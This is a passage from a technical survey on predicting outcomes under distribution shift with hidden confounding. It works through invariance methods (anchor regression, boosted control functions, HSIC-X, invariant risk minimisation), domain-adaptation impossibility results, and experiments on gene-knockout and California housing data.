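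Whether the implication holds depends on how Z varies, and Gnecco and colleagues treat continuous and categorical Z separately. For continuous Z, it holds if the functions are differentiable, the values of Z fill an open region, and the training inputs with any given value of RᵀX form a connected region. The derivative of D along the directions of M_0 is then zero at every training input, and there are no gaps between inputs with the same RᵀX across which D could change.

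With hospital labels, the inputs shift by fixed steps, and the data show only that D has the same value before and after each step. A flexible function can meet this condition without being constant. For example, take a single drug with X = Z + V, where the two training hospitals have Z = 0 and Z = 1 and V is uniform between −1 and 1. Let f_0(x) = x and U = sin(2πV) + ε, where ε again has variance 1. Because the sine repeats after a step of 1, sin(2πV) equals sin(2πX) in both hospitals. The data are therefore explained equally well by the function x with confounding and by x + sin(2πx) without it.

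For categorical Z, the analyst must therefore restrict the function class so that no difference between two candidate functions can repeat in this way. Polynomials of a fixed degree meet this requirement because a polynomial that repeats along a direction is constant along it. Regression forests and large neural networks do not meet it, so with few hospitals the result depends on how smooth a function the fitting method tends to produce.

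### Why the boosted control function is minimax

Gnecco and colleagues call a function invariant if its residual has the same distribution under every distribution of Z that might occur in use. An invariant most predictive function is an invariant function with the smallest expected squared error. Their optimality theorem connects this idea to the minimax problem:

$$\sup_{P} E_P[(Y-f_*(X))^2] = \inf_{h}\, \sup_{P} E_P[(Y-h(X))^2] ,$$

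where P ranges over the distributions that the possible distributions of Z produce. The theorem needs the shifts in Z to be strong enough that, at least in the limit, X reveals nothing about U beyond what RᵀX reveals.

The argument has three steps:

1. Under any distribution of Z, no predictor can have a smaller error than the average variance of U given X.
2. As Z varies more widely, the combinations that it moves say less and less about V. The lower bound therefore approaches the average variance of U given RᵀX.
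3. The boosted control function has exactly this error under every distribution of Z, so no predictor has a smaller robust risk.

In the example with two drugs, the lower bound is 1.33 if Z has variance 1 and 1.48 if it has variance 10. As the variance grows, the bound approaches 1.5, the constant error of the boosted control function. The theorem also implies that the boosted control function is an invariant most predictive function. Any invariant function has the same error everywhere, so one with an error below 1.5 would have a robust risk below the minimax value, which is impossible.

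Robustness to such strong shifts reduces accuracy under the training distribution. Error there exceeds that of least squares by the average squared difference between E[U | X] and E[U | RᵀX], which is 1.5 − 1.33 = 0.17 in the example. If a new hospital's Z cannot exceed 1.58 in absolute value, least squares has the smaller worst-case error at that hospital. An analyst who can justify such a limit should probably not use the boosted control function, which offers no way to trade robustness for accuracy. But unlike the minimax slope in the previous section, the boosted control function does not require the analyst to know how far new values of Z will move the inputs, as long as they move them in a direction seen in training.

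Like the earlier nonlinear results, the theorem also requires that the test inputs stay inside the training support or that the functions extrapolate beyond it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the need for strong shifts, which tend to push the inputs out of any bounded region. The distribution of RᵀX never changes, so only the directions of M_0 cause this problem.

### Weaker notions of invariance

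Many methods require less than invariance in this sense. Anchor regression with a large penalty pushes the residuals towards zero correlation with Z. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends this idea to ordered categories and to outcomes that are only partly observed, such as survival times in a study that ends early. The paper uses Bühlmann's term "diluted causality" for zero correlation between the residuals and Z.

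In a linear model, zero correlation is enough. The residual of a linear predictor is a linear function of Z plus noise, so if its correlation with every component of Z is zero, it does not depend on Z at all. Nonlinear predictors can have uncorrelated residuals that still depend on Z. Let X = Z + V with standard normal Z and V, let f_0(x) = x, and let U = V² − 1 + ε, with ε of variance 1 as before. The best predictor on the training distribution is

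$$E[Y \mid X = x] = x + \tfrac14(x^2-2) ,$$

with an error of 2.5, compared with 3 for f_0. Its residuals are already uncorrelated with Z, because E[ZX²] = 0, so a penalty on the correlation would leave it unchanged, however large the penalty. But at a hospital with Z = 3, its predictions are two units too high on average and its error is 8.4, while the error of f_0 remains 3.

Even full independence between residuals and Z in the training data may not be enough. In the sine example, the predictor x + sin(2πx) leaves the residual ε in both training hospitals, so it passes any test of independence, and its error of 1 is lower than the 1.5 of f_0. But at a new hospital with Z = ½, sin(2πX) equals −sin(2πV), so the predictor doubles the confounding term instead of removing it. Its error rises to 3, while that of f_0 stays at 1.5. Extrapolation in X does not cause this failure, because all of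 the new hospital's inputs lie inside the training support.

Gnecco and colleagues give similar examples, in which residuals are independent of Z in training but depend on it once Z takes new values. Their definition of invariance therefore refers to all the distributions of Z that might occur. Training data cannot confirm that a function is invariant in this sense, so the conditions on the model have to guarantee it.

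If a predictor's residuals are independent of Z in training, its expected loss is the same at every training value of Z, so the loss does not change when those values become more or less frequent. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, prove this for models in which Z may affect the inputs in any way, not just by adding to them. In the sine example, x + sin(2πx) therefore has an error of 1 in any mixture of patients from the two training hospitals.

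A second theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the best of these predictors is minimax. Under at least one possible distribution of Z, the inputs that Z affects must carry no information about the hidden causes beyond what the other inputs carry, and the inputs must keep their full support. The causal function need not be identified. If Z only adds to the inputs, though, the first condition generally fails unless the affected inputs were unconfounded from the start, because no finite shift completely hides V.

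### What full independence can identify

An instrument Z is an exogenous variable that affects the outcome only through the inputs. The classical approach relies on the outcome noise being uncorrelated with Z and with every function of Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that the usual justification, that Z has no direct effect on the outcome and shares no hidden cause with it, also implies that the noise is fully independent of Z. They show that independence identifies the causal function whenever zero correlation does, and sometimes when zero correlation does not.

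One such case is a binary Z with a nonlinear function. Under the classical approach, two hospitals provide only two equations, one for each average residual, so they cannot determine the three coefficients of a cubic function. Independence instead requires the whole distribution of the residuals to match between the hospitals, which determines all three coefficients in an example where X = Z + H + ε_X and all the noise is normal.

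Independence can even identify a causal effect when the inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example that amounts to

$$X = \pm H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + H + \varepsilon_Y ,$$

with independent standard normal H, ε_X and ε_Y. The sign is positive in one hospital and negative in the other, so the first gives higher doses to sicker patients and the second gives them lower doses. Doses have mean 0 and variance 2 in both. The least squares slopes are 1.5 and 0.5, and the causal slope is 1. For a candidate slope b, the residual variance is

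- (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 in the first hospital, and
- b² + (1 − b)² + 1 in the second.

The two are equal only at b = 1. The average residual is zero in both hospitals for every b, so the classical approach provides no information. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) also identifies linear effects without any change in the input distribution, but it uses changes in the outcome mechanism.

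Requiring the residuals to be independent of Z does not help when Z only adds to the inputs in too few directions. In the earlier example, x_1 and 2x_1 − x_2 both leave residuals that do not contain Z, so no test of independence can tell them apart. The additional power of independence comes from changes in the variance or shape of the inputs, from changes in the confounding, or from restrictions on a nonlinear function along the directions in which Z shifts the inputs.

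### What the independence assumption costs

Z must not affect the outcome noise in any way, including its variance. Suppose the first hospital in the last example measures the outcome less precisely, which adds independent error with variance 1. The causal slope is still 1, but the residual variances are now equal at b = 1.25. Because all the variables are normal, the residuals at this slope have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals. The analyst would accept the wrong slope, even with more data. At the true slope, the residuals would still be uncorrelated with Z, so a method based on zero correlation would still work if Z shifted the average dose enough to identify the effect.

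Independence is also harder to enforce computationally. Saengkyongam and colleagues minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only for independent variables. This problem is not convex, so their method, HSIC-X, starts from the least squares solution and restarts from random values if a test still detects dependence. In simulations with 1,000 observations, this did about as well as starting from the true coefficients. When Z changed only the variance of the input, HSIC-X was much more accurate than least squares, and the classical two-stage method was less accurate than either.

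A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds the prediction error to the objective to select an accurate function among those with nearly independent residuals. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested it in a simulation with two inputs and two hidden causes. Z changed mainly the variance of the first input, and the second input carried information about a hidden cause that Z did not affect. As the distribution of Z shifted, the least squares predictions became markedly worse. HSIC-X-pen did better in most cases than anchor regression, which does not cover such changes in variance. The true causal function had the most stable error, but for small shifts it predicted worse than HSIC-X-pen because it did not use the second input's information about the hidden cause.

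Saengkyongam and colleagues also re-analysed a well-known study of education and wages, with data on 3,010 young American men. Z records whether a man grew up near a four-year college. The estimates are the effect of one more year of education on the logarithm of the wage:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
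| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X interval is half as wide as the two-stage interval and, unlike the two-stage interval, excludes the least squares estimate. But it depends on the stronger assumption. If wages vary more among men who grew up near a college for reasons unrelated to their education, and the control variables do not account for this, the HSIC-X interval could be misleading. The two-stage interval would not have this problem.

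## What more environments and test data can identify

The results so far assume a fixed set of training environments. An analyst may be able to add data from more hospitals, collect inputs or outcomes from the new hospital, or run an experiment. Which of these helps depends on what the existing data do not identify.

### How many environments

In the linear shift model with d inputs, identifying the worst-case optimal predictor requires at least d + 1 environments if the environments differ only in their means. Methods that learn invariant features need the same number, for a related reason.

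*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with a label Y of 1 or −1. Some features have the same normal distribution given Y in every environment. The other d features are spurious, meaning their relation to Y varies between environments. Given Y, they are normal with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e² in environment e. The analyst sees an invertible function of all the features and has unlimited data from E environments.

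Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes that both the inputs and the representation are linear in the features:

- If E > d, then under mild non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that meets this requirement with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
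- If E ≤ d and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation meets the requirement, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on the invariant features alone. IRM therefore prefers it.

The count comes from a system of equations. Let pᵀz be a weighted sum of the spurious features z. In environment e, the log-odds of Y given this sum equal the sum times 2pᵀμ_e/(σ_e²‖p‖²). This factor is the same in every environment if pᵀμ_e = cσ_e² for a common number c. These E equations have d + 1 unknowns, c and the d entries of p. A nonzero solution always exists when E ≤ d, and usually none exists when E > d.

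For example, suppose an invariant feature has mean Y, and two spurious features have mean (Y, 0) at one hospital and (0, Y) at another. All three are independent with variance 1, so the sum of the spurious features has mean Y and variance 2 at both hospitals. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature is wrong for 16% of patients. Adding the sum as a second feature reduces the error to 11% at both hospitals, but the error rises to 50% at a third hospital where the spurious features have mean (−Y, −Y).

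Training on the third hospital as well would have ruled out every such sum. If that hospital had mean (Y/2, Y/2) instead, adding it would not have helped, because the sum has the same distribution there as at the first two. The non-degeneracy conditions exclude such cases, so an analyst should count only environments that differ in independent ways.

When E ≤ d and the means are linearly independent, IRM can even accept a predictor that uses no invariant features. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that, if the classes are not too unbalanced, this predictor does better than the invariant one in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is stronger than the invariant signal.

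### When more environments do not help

Having more than d environments is no longer enough when the representation is nonlinear. For Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features near the training environments' means and keeps all features elsewhere. In high dimensions, nearly all training patients fall near those means. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius about 39 around the means, the share of patients outside the balls is below 10⁻¹³. The predictor therefore looks almost perfectly invariant in training, and the penalty that IRM uses in practice is close to zero.

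At a new hospital whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every patient falls outside the balls, and the predictor uses the spurious features as ordinary training would. Its error can approach or exceed 97.5% if the ordinarily trained classifier also weights those features in a way that works reasonably well in every training environment, and the new hospital reverses their correlations strongly enough. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. As in the section on nonlinear models, the training data do not constrain a flexible function where they have no cases.

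Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail with only two binary inputs. The inputs X₁ and X₂ and the label Y are each 1 or −1. X₁ differs from Y in 10% of cases in every environment, while X₂ differs from Y in a share β of cases, where β varies across environments. The full IRM problem is hard to solve, so the practical version restricts the final classifier to multiplying the representation by a number. With squared error, a predictor φ counts as invariant if E[φ(X)²] = E[φ(X)Y] in every training environment.

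Let φ equal a when both inputs are 1 and b when only X₁ is 1, and let it change sign when both inputs do. The condition becomes

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1) .$$

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the condition at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Equating the coefficients of β gives 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b. Either a = b, which gives the zero predictor and 0.8X₁, or a + b = 1.25, which gives (a, b) = (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96). The last two predictors depend on X₂, but no further environment of this kind can rule them out.

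In the table, the loss is half the mean squared error, and the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.8X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, (0.96, 0.29) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM does worse than ordinary training once the correlation with X₂ reverses. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 does not change the predictor it chooses. The full version of IRM would choose 0.8X₁, so the failure comes from the simplification rather than the data.

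The full version of IRM can also select a predictor with a higher worst-case loss. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are both invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and determines how often X₂ is zero. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second, whose loss can approach 0.50 elsewhere. The data identify both invariant predictors, but the choice between them depends on the robustness set, here the values of θ that might occur in use. More training environments with negative θ would not determine that set.

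Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in training extends to unseen environments. They suppose a parameter θ determines each environment's distribution. If the distribution depends on θ only continuously, an analyst who has every environment with θ between 0 and ¼ may still not know which predictors are invariant between ¼ and 1. Proposition 8 assumes the dependence is analytic, so its behaviour on a small interval determines it everywhere. If X and Y also take finitely many values and the range of θ is open and connected, almost any two environments have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. For the practical version of IRM, the proof requires the training environments to fill a positive volume in the space of θ, so there must be infinitely many of them.

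With finite samples, there may be no exactly invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues slightly changed the error rates in three training environments to imitate sampling noise, for instance from 0.25 to 0.245 and 0.255. Practical IRM with an exact constraint then predicted zero for every case.

### Using covariances to need fewer environments

The count of d + 1 assumes that each environment contributes little beyond one new mean vector. A covariance matrix contains many more numbers than a mean vector, and Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) use covariance matrices in *Iterative Feature Matching* to reduce the required number of environments to roughly the logarithm of d.

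In this setting, the model is still normal with linear inputs, but the spurious features can have a different covariance matrix in each environment. Each matrix is the sum of an arbitrary bounded part and a random part GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal variables. The random part makes it unlikely that spurious features look the same in several environments by coincidence.

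In each round, their algorithm takes a few unused environments and looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments given Y are the same in all of them. It keeps only those combinations. The invariant features always remain, and each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. By Theorem 4.1, the algorithm finds the optimal invariant classifier after O(log d) rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(d)). The number of environments per round depends only logarithmically on the dimensions and on the bound for the arbitrary part. The theorem also requires unlimited data from each environment and a known number of invariant features.

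Even with random covariances, IRM can still accept a representation that contains only spurious features if E ≤ d and the spurious means are linearly independent. Ordinary training has a similar problem. Suppose E ≤ d, the invariant features are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the arbitrary part is a multiple of the identity matrix. Then any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means change sign. The required accuracy can be barely above 50% if each invariant feature carries little information.

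Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumptions, so the logarithm is not a fundamental limit, although they consider this algorithm very brittle. Fewer environments can also be enough in linear regression, because DRIG uses differences in variance that anchor regression ignores. For example, a single hospital that adds independent variation to every dose puts every direction into S.

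### Synthetic environments

An analyst could try to create environments from existing records instead of finding new hospitals. Yang and colleagues do this by giving each patient a weight w(X) that depends only on the inputs and averages 1. Their Proposition 2.1 shows that the weights change the distribution of X but leave the conditional distribution of Y given X unchanged.

Such environments add no shift directions in the sense of the linear model, because a real shift also changes the relation between inputs and outcome under hidden confounding. In the example with two observationally equivalent models, suppose all the variables are normally distributed. The analyst can reweight the unshifted hospital's records so that the second dose averages 3 instead of 0. The average outcome in the reweighted records is then 3 under either model. At a real hospital that gives every patient three more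 units, the average outcome is 0 in model 1 and 3 in model 2. Treating the synthetic hospital as real would lead the analyst to choose model 2 even if model 1 is true.

Weights also cannot create patients with inputs outside the training support, but they can be used to test a predictor on different mixtures of the existing patients. Yang and colleagues weight patients by their predicted values and penalise predictors whose error changes under this weighting. It is enough to compare the overall error with the error among patients whose predictions fall below each threshold. For a finite penalty, the objective equals the worst-case error over such reweightings, minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting.

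This guarantee holds even with hidden confounding, but it covers only changes in how often each predicted value occurs. With several real environments, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one and add it to the DRIG objective. DRIG then protects against shifts in the directions where those environments differ.

### Test inputs without outcomes

The new hospital may be able to supply its patients' inputs before their outcomes are known. In the linear shift model, the analyst can then use these inputs to determine the size of the shift instead of guessing it. Their second-moment matrix equals E[AAᵀ] + Σ_η, so subtracting the reference hospital's matrix gives E[AAᵀ]. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the test inputs' second-moment matrix itself as M_test, which is slightly more cautious.

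This resolves some of the earlier impossibility examples. With the new hospital's records, an analyst could measure directly how far a guideline score outside the training range moves the average dose. In the example where doctors set the dose in proportion to a hidden severity score, the best slope is β* + 1/(iσ), and iσ is the standard deviation of the dose at the new hospital. An analyst who knows that doctors there set the dose this way can therefore compute the slope without any outcomes.

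Test inputs also show whether the shift lies in S. If it does not, its effect on the outcome remains unknown, as in the two-model example.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this limitation also exists without hidden confounding. Their learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled test cases. They examine three assumptions:

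- The two input distributions are similar.
- Some classifier in a given class has a low error in both environments.
- The conditional distribution of Y given X does not change, which is known as covariate shift.

They show that covariate shift together with only one of the other two does not guarantee success for any algorithm.

In a version of one of their examples, the training hospital gives only odd doses and none of its patients deteriorate, while the new hospital gives only even doses and all of its patients do. Over a wide range of doses, every interval contains nearly the same share of each hospital's patients, so the input distributions are similar in the theory's sense. A single rule, based on whether the dose is even, gives the right label at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds. Yet the threshold that best fits the training data is wrong for nearly every new patient.

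No algorithm could avoid this, because the analyst would have exactly the same data if none of the new hospital's patients deteriorated. For any classifier, the error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Assuming that one threshold works well at both hospitals would rule out the bad case, but the assumption is about outcomes the analyst has not seen.

Ben-David and colleagues note that the example still works if each hospital gives the other's doses to a tiny share of its patients. Unlimited training data would then reveal the right labels, so the obstacle is sample size, unlike in the two-model example, where no amount of training data helps. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about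 how the environments are related. But in some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled test cases, which are usually cheaper.

Reweighting the training inputs to match the test inputs is not safe either. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that the available data cannot distinguish, where reweighting greatly improves predictions in one task and makes them much worse in the other.

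Recent error bounds still contain the unknown term. A standard bound on a classifier's test error has three parts: its training error, a measure of how the two input distributions differ, and the joint error, which is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves over both environments. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the training error from the bound by changing the training objective. The joint error remains, and the analyst generally cannot estimate it without test outcomes. Stavropoulos also studies learners that may abstain when they detect a shift in the inputs, which is reasonable if an unfamiliar shift could be harmful.

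### Generative Invariance

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, use unlabelled test inputs to adapt a linear predictor to a new hospital. Their main assumption is that the covariance K between the inputs and the outcome noise is the same in every environment. This holds in the linear shift model, where shifts are independent of the noise. If μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance matrix of the test inputs, the best linear predictor at the new hospital is

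$$\beta^{*\top}x + K^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0) .$$

The first term is the causal effect of the inputs. The second uses a patient's deviation from the hospital's own average as a sign of the hidden causes.

In the dosing example from the first section, the formula gives the conditional mean 2x − t at a hospital that raises every dose by t. Its error is 3 for every t, compared with 5 for the causal slope. To use the formula, the analyst needs a group of test patients to estimate μ₀ and Σ₀.

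The analyst must still learn β* and K from labelled training data. García Meixide and Ríos Insua regress Y on the inputs and on their deviations from each hospital's mean. This regression identifies both quantities if the hospitals' mean input vectors span the whole input space (their Theorem 2.3). Like anchor regression, the method learns causal effects only from differences in means.

With one input and no intercept, a single hospital is enough to identify β* if its average dose is not zero. The noise has mean zero, so E[Y] = β*E[X], and dividing the average outcome by the average dose gives β*. This works only because the model assumes that the average outcome is zero at a dose of zero. Suppose the causal slope is 1 and the average dose is 2, but patients who receive none of the drug have an average outcome of 10. The average outcome is then 12, and the method returns a slope of 6. With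 an unknown intercept, the analyst needs the usual two hospitals with different average doses.

*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* later gives a Bayesian version of the one-hospital case. As the average input approaches zero, identification weakens until the data determine only the sum of the causal slope and the confounding slope. The posterior distribution of the causal slope then approaches the prior. The analyst still gets a finite interval, but it reflects the prior rather than evidence about the drug.

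The assumption about K can also fail undetected. In an example from the previous section, one hospital gave higher doses to sicker patients and another gave them lower doses, but the distribution of doses was the same at both. Suppose the analyst knows that the causal slope is 1 and takes K from the first hospital. The adapted slope is 1.5, with an error of 1.5 at the first hospital and 3.5 at the second. The causal slope has an error of 2 at both. The analyst cannot detect the problem from unlabelled records, because they look the same at the two hospitals.

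### A few outcomes from the new hospital

In the two-model example, suppose the new hospital gives every patient t more units of the second drug. The average outcome changes by 0 in model 1 and by t in model 2. The formula of García Meixide and Ríos Insua gives 1.5x₁ + x₂ − t in model 1 and 1.5x₁ + x₂ in model 2, so the two predictions differ by t for every patient.

Very few outcomes can be enough to distinguish the two models. The residual Y − 1.5X₁ − X₂ has variance 0.75 in both models, with mean −t in model 1 and 0 in model 2. For t = 3, the average residual of four patients has a standard error of 0.43. If the noise is normal, choosing the model whose predicted mean is closer to this average picks the wrong model about 0.03% of the time.

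When the shift is small, telling the two models apart takes many more patient outcomes, but confusing them also matters less. With t = 0.1, the same reliability takes 3,600 outcomes, and confusing the models raises the worst-case error by only about 0.0001.

The new hospital may shift inputs in directions outside S. If it shifts every patient by the same vector a, two equivalent models whose causal coefficients differ by α predict average outcomes that differ by αᵀa. The analyst therefore needs to estimate only one number to make predictions at that hospital, however many inputs have shifted. If the hospital changes only the variance of the doses, the average outcome stays the same, and the analyst has to examine how outcomes vary with dose. If the shift in the second dose has a second moment of 9, the slope of the outcome on that dose is 0.1 in model 1 and 1 in model 2.

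Without a structural model, the analyst has to learn more from the few test cases. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, show how to weight training errors against test errors, given the sample sizes, the distance between the environments and the complexity of the function class. Their bound is never worse than the bound for using the test cases alone. In the linear shift model, the analyst can instead use the new outcomes only to estimate α and take everything else from the training hospitals.

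An average outcome cannot separate the effect of the dose from other changes at the hospital. Suppose model 1 is true, the new hospital gives three extra units of the second drug, and better nursing raises every outcome by 2. The analyst would estimate that the drug raises the outcome by 2/3 per unit. Predictions at this hospital would still be right on average, because the correction includes the nursing effect. Predictions would be too high by 4 at another hospital that gives six extra units but has ordinary nursing.

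### Choosing the next environment

An analyst who can choose where to collect outcomes should look for shifts outside S that might also occur when the predictor is used. The analyst can compare candidate hospitals using only their input records, which show how each hospital differs from the reference. Another hospital where only the first dose differs would add precision but no new shift direction.

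If there are several new directions, the formula for the minimax predictor shows which ones matter most. When the assumed causal coefficients are wrong by α, the robust risk exceeds its minimum by

$$\alpha^\top M_{\text{test}}\,(M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}M_{\text{test}}\,\alpha .$$

Suppose that two drugs have never shifted in training, that Σ_η is the identity matrix, and that the shifts in the two doses are uncorrelated, with second moments of up to 9 and 1. An error of one unit in the first drug's effect raises the worst-case risk by 8.1, compared with 0.5 for the second. The analyst should therefore study the first drug, unless the second drug's effect is much more uncertain. If the second effect were uncertain by five units and the first by only one, the second would add 12.5 to the risk, and the analyst should study that drug instead.

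Raising both doses equally for all patients in a hospital would reveal only the sum of the two effects. Adding a small random amount to each dose, independently for each drug and patient, separates the effects within a single hospital. This also solves the nursing problem, because better nursing raises the outcomes of patients with larger and smaller random amounts alike. Halving the random amounts requires four times as many patients for the same precision, which matters when safety limits how far doctors can change a dose.

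With a nonlinear causal function, the experiment must also include the doses that will occur in use.

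## Experiments on familiar and new shifts

In a simulation, researchers can choose whether the test shift lies in S, the span of the training shifts. With real data they rarely know whether it does, because a new hospital or region differs from the training environments in many ways. Several studies have tested the robust methods on real data, but only the gene-expression study by Kostin and colleagues deliberately varies how much of the test data comes from new shift directions.

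### Simulations with known shift directions

The simulations of Kostin and colleagues, described earlier, included both kinds of shift. The error of anchor regression levelled off as familiar shifts grew. Under shifts in two new directions, it rose much more steeply than the error of the worst-case robust predictor, which minimises the worst-case robust risk. The new shifts were comparatively small, with an expected squared length of at most 4, while that of the familiar shifts was about 34.

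Both robust methods used information that an analyst would not have. Anchor regression used the true strength of the familiar shifts, and the worst-case robust predictor also used the true strength of the new ones. The simulations therefore confirm that the formulas work with finite samples, but they do not show how well an analyst could choose these strengths, or how often real causal effects are as unfavourable as the ones chosen for the simulations.

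Gnecco and colleagues tested the boosted control function only on larger shifts in familiar directions. Their simulations have ten inputs, five exogenous variables and 1,000 training observations. At test time, the standard deviation of Z was up to ten times as large as in training. The error of the boosted control function stayed roughly constant and was lower than that of the true causal function, which doesn't use the information about the hidden causes contained in the unshifted combinations of inputs. An ordinary random forest became much worse under large shifts, especially when Z moved the inputs in many directions. When there were many such directions but Z did not change, the forest predicted better than the boosted control function.

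The causal function in these simulations was a decision tree, which is constant beyond its outermost splits. A random forest also predicts constants outside the training range, so the design avoids most of the difficulty of extrapolating in X.

In a separate simulation with five true shift directions, Gnecco and colleagues estimated the directions from data. As the sample grew, the estimated span approached the true one quickly when Z had a strong effect on the inputs, but much more slowly when the effect was weak. An analyst working with real data may therefore be unable to tell exactly which directions are familiar.

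### Gene knockouts

Kostin and colleagues use gene-expression data on 622 genes in 162,751 cells. In some cells, experimenters had suppressed a single gene (a "knockout" in the paper's terms). Another 10,691 cells were unperturbed. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that are always active in unperturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

Each target gene had three training sets. Each set contained the unperturbed cells and 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was knocked out. The test sets mixed other cells from the same knockout with cells from the knockouts of the other two inputs. Cells from these unseen knockouts made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells.

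The comparison included least squares, anchor regression, DRIG, the worst-case robust predictor and invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all training environments. The ranking depended on the share of unseen knockouts:

| Share of unseen knockouts | Lowest error | Least squares against anchor regression and DRIG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG | Worse |
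| 33% | Worst-case robust predictor | Better |
| 67% | Worst-case robust predictor | Better |
| 100% | Worst-case robust predictor | Better |

The worst-case robust predictor's lead grew as the share of unseen knockouts increased. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance methods rose considerably. These errors appear as curves averaged over the 28 targets and three training sets, without a table of values.

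The appendix describes no tuning on test data. Anchor regression, DRIG and the worst-case robust predictor all used γ = 50. The worst-case robust predictor also used C_ker = 1 as its bound on the unidentified part of the causal coefficients. Kostin and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values.

The same γ can give very different amounts of protection, depending on how anchor regression weights the environments. The 20 knockout cells are about 0.2% of a training set. If anchor regression weights environments by their share of the data, γ = 50 protects against shifts about 0.3 times as large as the training knockout. With equal weights, it would protect against shifts five times as large as the knockout. The worst-case robust predictor doesn't depend on this weighting, because the study used the identity matrix to describe its test shifts. The study would be more informative if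 it compared the methods over a range of γ.

If the value of 50 also applies to the new directions, the worst-case robust predictor's risk formula implies that it gives a new direction no weight unless that direction's covariance with the prediction error exceeds γ′C_ker = 50. That would be extremely large for expression data on the usual logarithmic scale, so the predictor probably ignored every direction it treated as new. A simpler method that drops those directions from the start might have done equally well, but the comparison did not include one.

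**Why least squares beat anchor regression.** A small example shows how least squares can do better under a new shift. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and training shifts only the first. In the model where the second input has no causal effect, let both inputs have a covariance of 1 with the outcome noise. Least squares in the unshifted environment gives the second input a coefficient of 0.67. As its penalty grows, anchor regression relies less on the first input as a sign of the hidden causes and more on the second, whose coefficient approaches 1. This helps if only the first input shifts again, but it increases the risk under a new shift in the second. With C_ker = 1, the worst-case risk grows by 4 for each unit of γ′ with anchor regression, compared with 2.8 with least squares. The same may have happened in the gene study, since its inputs were all chosen for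 their correlation with the target and are probably correlated with each other.

The data also depart from the linear shift model. Suppressing a gene can reduce the variation in its activity, whereas an independent shift can only add variation. To vary the strength of the shift, the experiment used the cells whose expression of the knocked-out gene was closest to its mean without the perturbation. That selection depends on each cell's noise, so the resulting shift is not independent of the noise. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the worst-case robust predictor performs well here, and the paper calls its good performance surprising.

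### New regions

Gnecco and colleagues also applied the boosted control function to 1990 census data on house prices in 20,640 small areas of California. They predicted the median house value from seven inputs, including income, house age and average temperature. Latitude and longitude served as Z, so the method used them in training but not for prediction.

The authors divided the state along the 35th parallel and the 120th meridian, trained in one part and tested in the rest. They compared the boosted control function with ordinary gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees, and with predicting the average price everywhere. The boosted control function had a lower error than ordinary boosting in three of the splits:

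- training in the north and testing in the south
- training in the southwest and testing in the rest of the state
- training everywhere except the southeast and testing there

In the other splits, and on held-out areas from the training regions, the two methods did about equally well.

Part of the advantage may come from a difference in learning rates. The boosted control function estimated its main component with a rate of 0.025, chosen to avoid overfitting, while ordinary boosting used 0.05. Running ordinary boosting at 0.025 would show how much this matters. The ten repetitions of each split used different random subsets of the training areas but the same test region, so the variation between them is weak evidence of how the methods would do in another region.

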